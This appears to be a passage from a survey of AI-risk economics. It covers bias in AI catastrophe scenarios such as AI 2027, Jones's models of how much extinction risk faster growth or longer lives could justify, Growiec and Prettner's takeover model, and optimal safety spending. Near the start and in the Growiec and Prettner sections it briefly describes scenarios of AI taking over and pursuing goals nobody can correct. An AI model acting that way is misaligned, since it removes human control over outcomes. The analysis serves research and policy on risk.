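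Improbable details alone are not a good reason to dismiss a scenario. *AI 2027* could be wrong about every date and company and still be right that people will lose control of AI. The useful probability is the total for all scenarios with the same ending, and a single scenario isn't enough to estimate it.

Nor does counting stories help. Growiec and Prettner describe five ways in which AI could cause doom after taking over:

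- It cares about something other than people.
- Its picture of human needs leaves out something vital, such as breathable air.
- It counts something lethal, such as a new drug, as a benefit.
- It lets dangerous side effects of growth build up.
- It stops working after people have come to depend on it.

These scenario studies describe only one way to reach abundance, and conclude that many plausible scenarios lead to doom and fewer to a "post-scarcity" future. But counting the ways to fail doesn't measure the risk unless we also know how likely each one is. An airliner can crash in many ways and land safely in only one, yet nearly all airliners land safely.

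Writers also choose which futures to describe. Aaronson and Barak say they concentrate on extreme cases, assign no probabilities, and think the world could end up with a mixture of them. The AI Futures Project wrote the extinction ending of *AI 2027* first, because it seemed the most plausible continuation. Starting from the same point, it then worked out what would most likely have kept people in control. Two endings of similar length are therefore not necessarily equally likely.

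Planners have good reason to choose extreme scenarios. Sarma and colleagues compare AI scenarios with military contingencies, such as a crisis over Taiwan, which governments prepare for because the consequences would be serious, even if they think the chance is low. But it would be a mistake to read a collection of such scenarios as a forecast.

A simple calculation shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with one peak, and writers' interest in an outcome grows with the square of its distance from the middle. The published scenarios will then have two peaks, each about 1.4 standard deviations from the centre. Only 3% of scenarios will fall within half a standard deviation of the centre, although 38% of the probability lies there. Someone who learned about AI from these scenarios would expect a golden age or a disaster, even though outcomes near the middle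 are the most likely.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

Some economists skip the stories and ask how large a chance of catastrophe the gains would be worth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets up the simplest version. Charles Jones, who helped to build the bottleneck model of growth, supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to use it. With *g* for the growth rate, *δ* for the yearly risk and *u*(*c*) for the welfare that people get from consumption *c*, it maximises

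e^(−*δT*) · *u*(*c*), where *c* = e^(*gT*).

The first factor is the chance of surviving. Today's consumption is 1, and being dead has a value of zero.

Whether society should go ahead with AI depends on how much people value being alive compared with consuming more. American policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. At that value, the 1% risk of death from another year of AI is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so society should go ahead. But life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, and society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

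How soon that happens depends on *γ*, which measures how fast extra income loses its value.

| *γ* | Value of an extra dollar once income has doubled | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a half | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | a quarter | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | an eighth | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If *γ* is 2, for example, and average consumption is *c* times today's, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1 years of consumption at that level. That value rises from 6 to 10 when *c* reaches 11/7, or about 1.57, which takes four and a half years at 10% growth. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected cost starts at 12%, and society should never use the AI, whatever *γ* is. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the results show what the decision depends on, not what anyone should do.

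People in the same country could reasonably disagree about the gamble. With *γ* at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times theirs. The poorer person would want to continue the gamble until their consumption had tripled, and the richer one would want to stop immediately.

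### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble when society adopts AI. When *γ* is 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and approaches 7 as consumption grows. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, and at a discount rate of 2% the average value of future years is 6.5. If AI brings unlimited consumption at once, each year is worth 7 to those who survive. The gamble is then worthwhile only if the chance of survival multiplied by 7 is more than 6.5, which means a risk below 7.1%. The acceptable risk is this low because people who already live well have little to gain from even unlimited consumption.

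The value of extra years of life has no such ceiling. Half of the 2% discount rate represents each person's yearly chance of dying. If AI halved that chance to 0.5%, life expectancy in the model would double from 100 to 200 years, and the discount rate would fall to 1.5%. The value of the future with AI would rise from 350 (7/0.02) to 467 (7/0.015), compared with 325 (6.5/0.02) without AI. Society should then accept any risk up to 30% (1 − 325/467).

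| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Each percentage is the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking. Medicine therefore matters far more to this calculation than economic growth does, and Amodei's predictions about lifespan matter more than his predictions about income.

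The result relies on treating extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Jones acknowledges that his model does not distinguish between a tenth of the population dying and a 10% chance that everyone dies. Many people think the second is much worse, because extinction would also end everything humanity might do later. Maxipok, the rule that minimising existential catastrophe comes first, builds on that intuition.

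The effect of giving more weight to future generations depends on whether AI lengthens lives. As the discount rate approaches zero, the acceptable risk also falls to zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If it does, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in one of Jones's examples, because every later generation also lives longer. Few people would accept a 90% chance of extinction in exchange for longer lives, which suggests that the model leaves out something they care about.

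Jones's model also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the risk is 10% today but ten years of safety research would halve it. In the worked example where AI does not lengthen lives, the average value of adopting AI now is 6.3 on a scale with a maximum of 7, compared with 6.5 for never adopting it and 6.55 for waiting ten years. Tom Houlden adds the option of a pause to Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. He found an error in his code in August 2025, and in the corrected version a pause is the best choice in some cases.

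### A much stricter limit

Growiec and Prettner ask almost the same question but reach a far more cautious answer. They compare growth of 1.75% a year under human control with growth of 30% a year after an AI takeover that might kill everyone. With a discount rate of 3% and *γ* at 1.5, which they consider realistic, a planner acting for all of humanity should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner should accept the takeover only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If the danger kept growing with consumption, the planner should never accept it.

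They criticise Jones for treating extinction as a risk that people face only once. An AI system could seem safe for fifty years and then cause a disaster because nobody can correct its goals. The criticism is fair, but the delay explains little of the difference, since the 0.28% also refers to a one-off risk.

Most of the difference comes from how they value life. Jones chooses his numbers so that a year of life today is worth six years' consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. That multiple is not believable, though the number is close to an American's annual consumption in dollars. It implies that people already enjoy 99.5% of the highest possible welfare, so AI could raise their welfare only slightly, and that a year of life is worth about 430 years'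 consumption. Changing only the value of a year of life to Jones's six raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

The acceptable risk also depends heavily on *γ*, falling from 45% when *γ* is 1 to about 0.001% when it is 2. The planner has only two options. The tree includes a future in which powerful AI speeds up growth while people stay in charge, but the welfare calculation assumes growth no faster than today's under human control. Adding that option would make a risky takeover less attractive, so leaving it out works against the paper's own conclusion.

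Growiec and Prettner also estimate that, with *γ* at 1, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The share is large, but an economy growing by 30% a year would make up the loss in seven years. The figure is the value of removing the whole risk with certainty. It doesn't show that spending that much would remove the risk, so it can't by itself support their conclusion that the world spends far too little on safety.

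### How much to spend on safety

Jones's later paper deals with that problem directly by asking how much the spending achieves. It starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar effort might be worthwhile. The share of income to spend, *s*, then follows from

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

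Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Policymakers value an American life at around $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of a life in years of consumption gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so society should spend almost 2% of its income on reducing the risk.

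In the full model, how much further spending reduces the risk depends on how much society has already spent. Jones's central case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If the risk is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%. Across a wide range of assumptions, the best level of spending averages above 8% of GDP, and spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most cases. These figures exclude the welfare of future generations.

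Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has grown since then, but 1% of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, several thousand times the 2020 figure.

Nobody knows how much safety spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's central case, such spending stops being worthwhile if a whole year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the avoidable risk. Early research could easily be more effective than that, since only a few hundred people worked on the problem in 2022 and simple precautions may still be available. But hundreds of billions of dollars could not quickly produce a proportionate number of skilled researchers, and some of the money might pay for work that makes AI more capable as well as safer.

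The size of the risk matters just as much. With the other assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile in Jones's model only if the chance of extinction over the decade is above roughly 0.24%. The superforecasters' median in the persuasion tournament was 0.38% by 2100, or about 0.05% per decade if the risk is spread evenly, which is too low to justify any spending. The AI experts' 3% is about 0.4% per decade, enough to justify spending several per cent of GDP.
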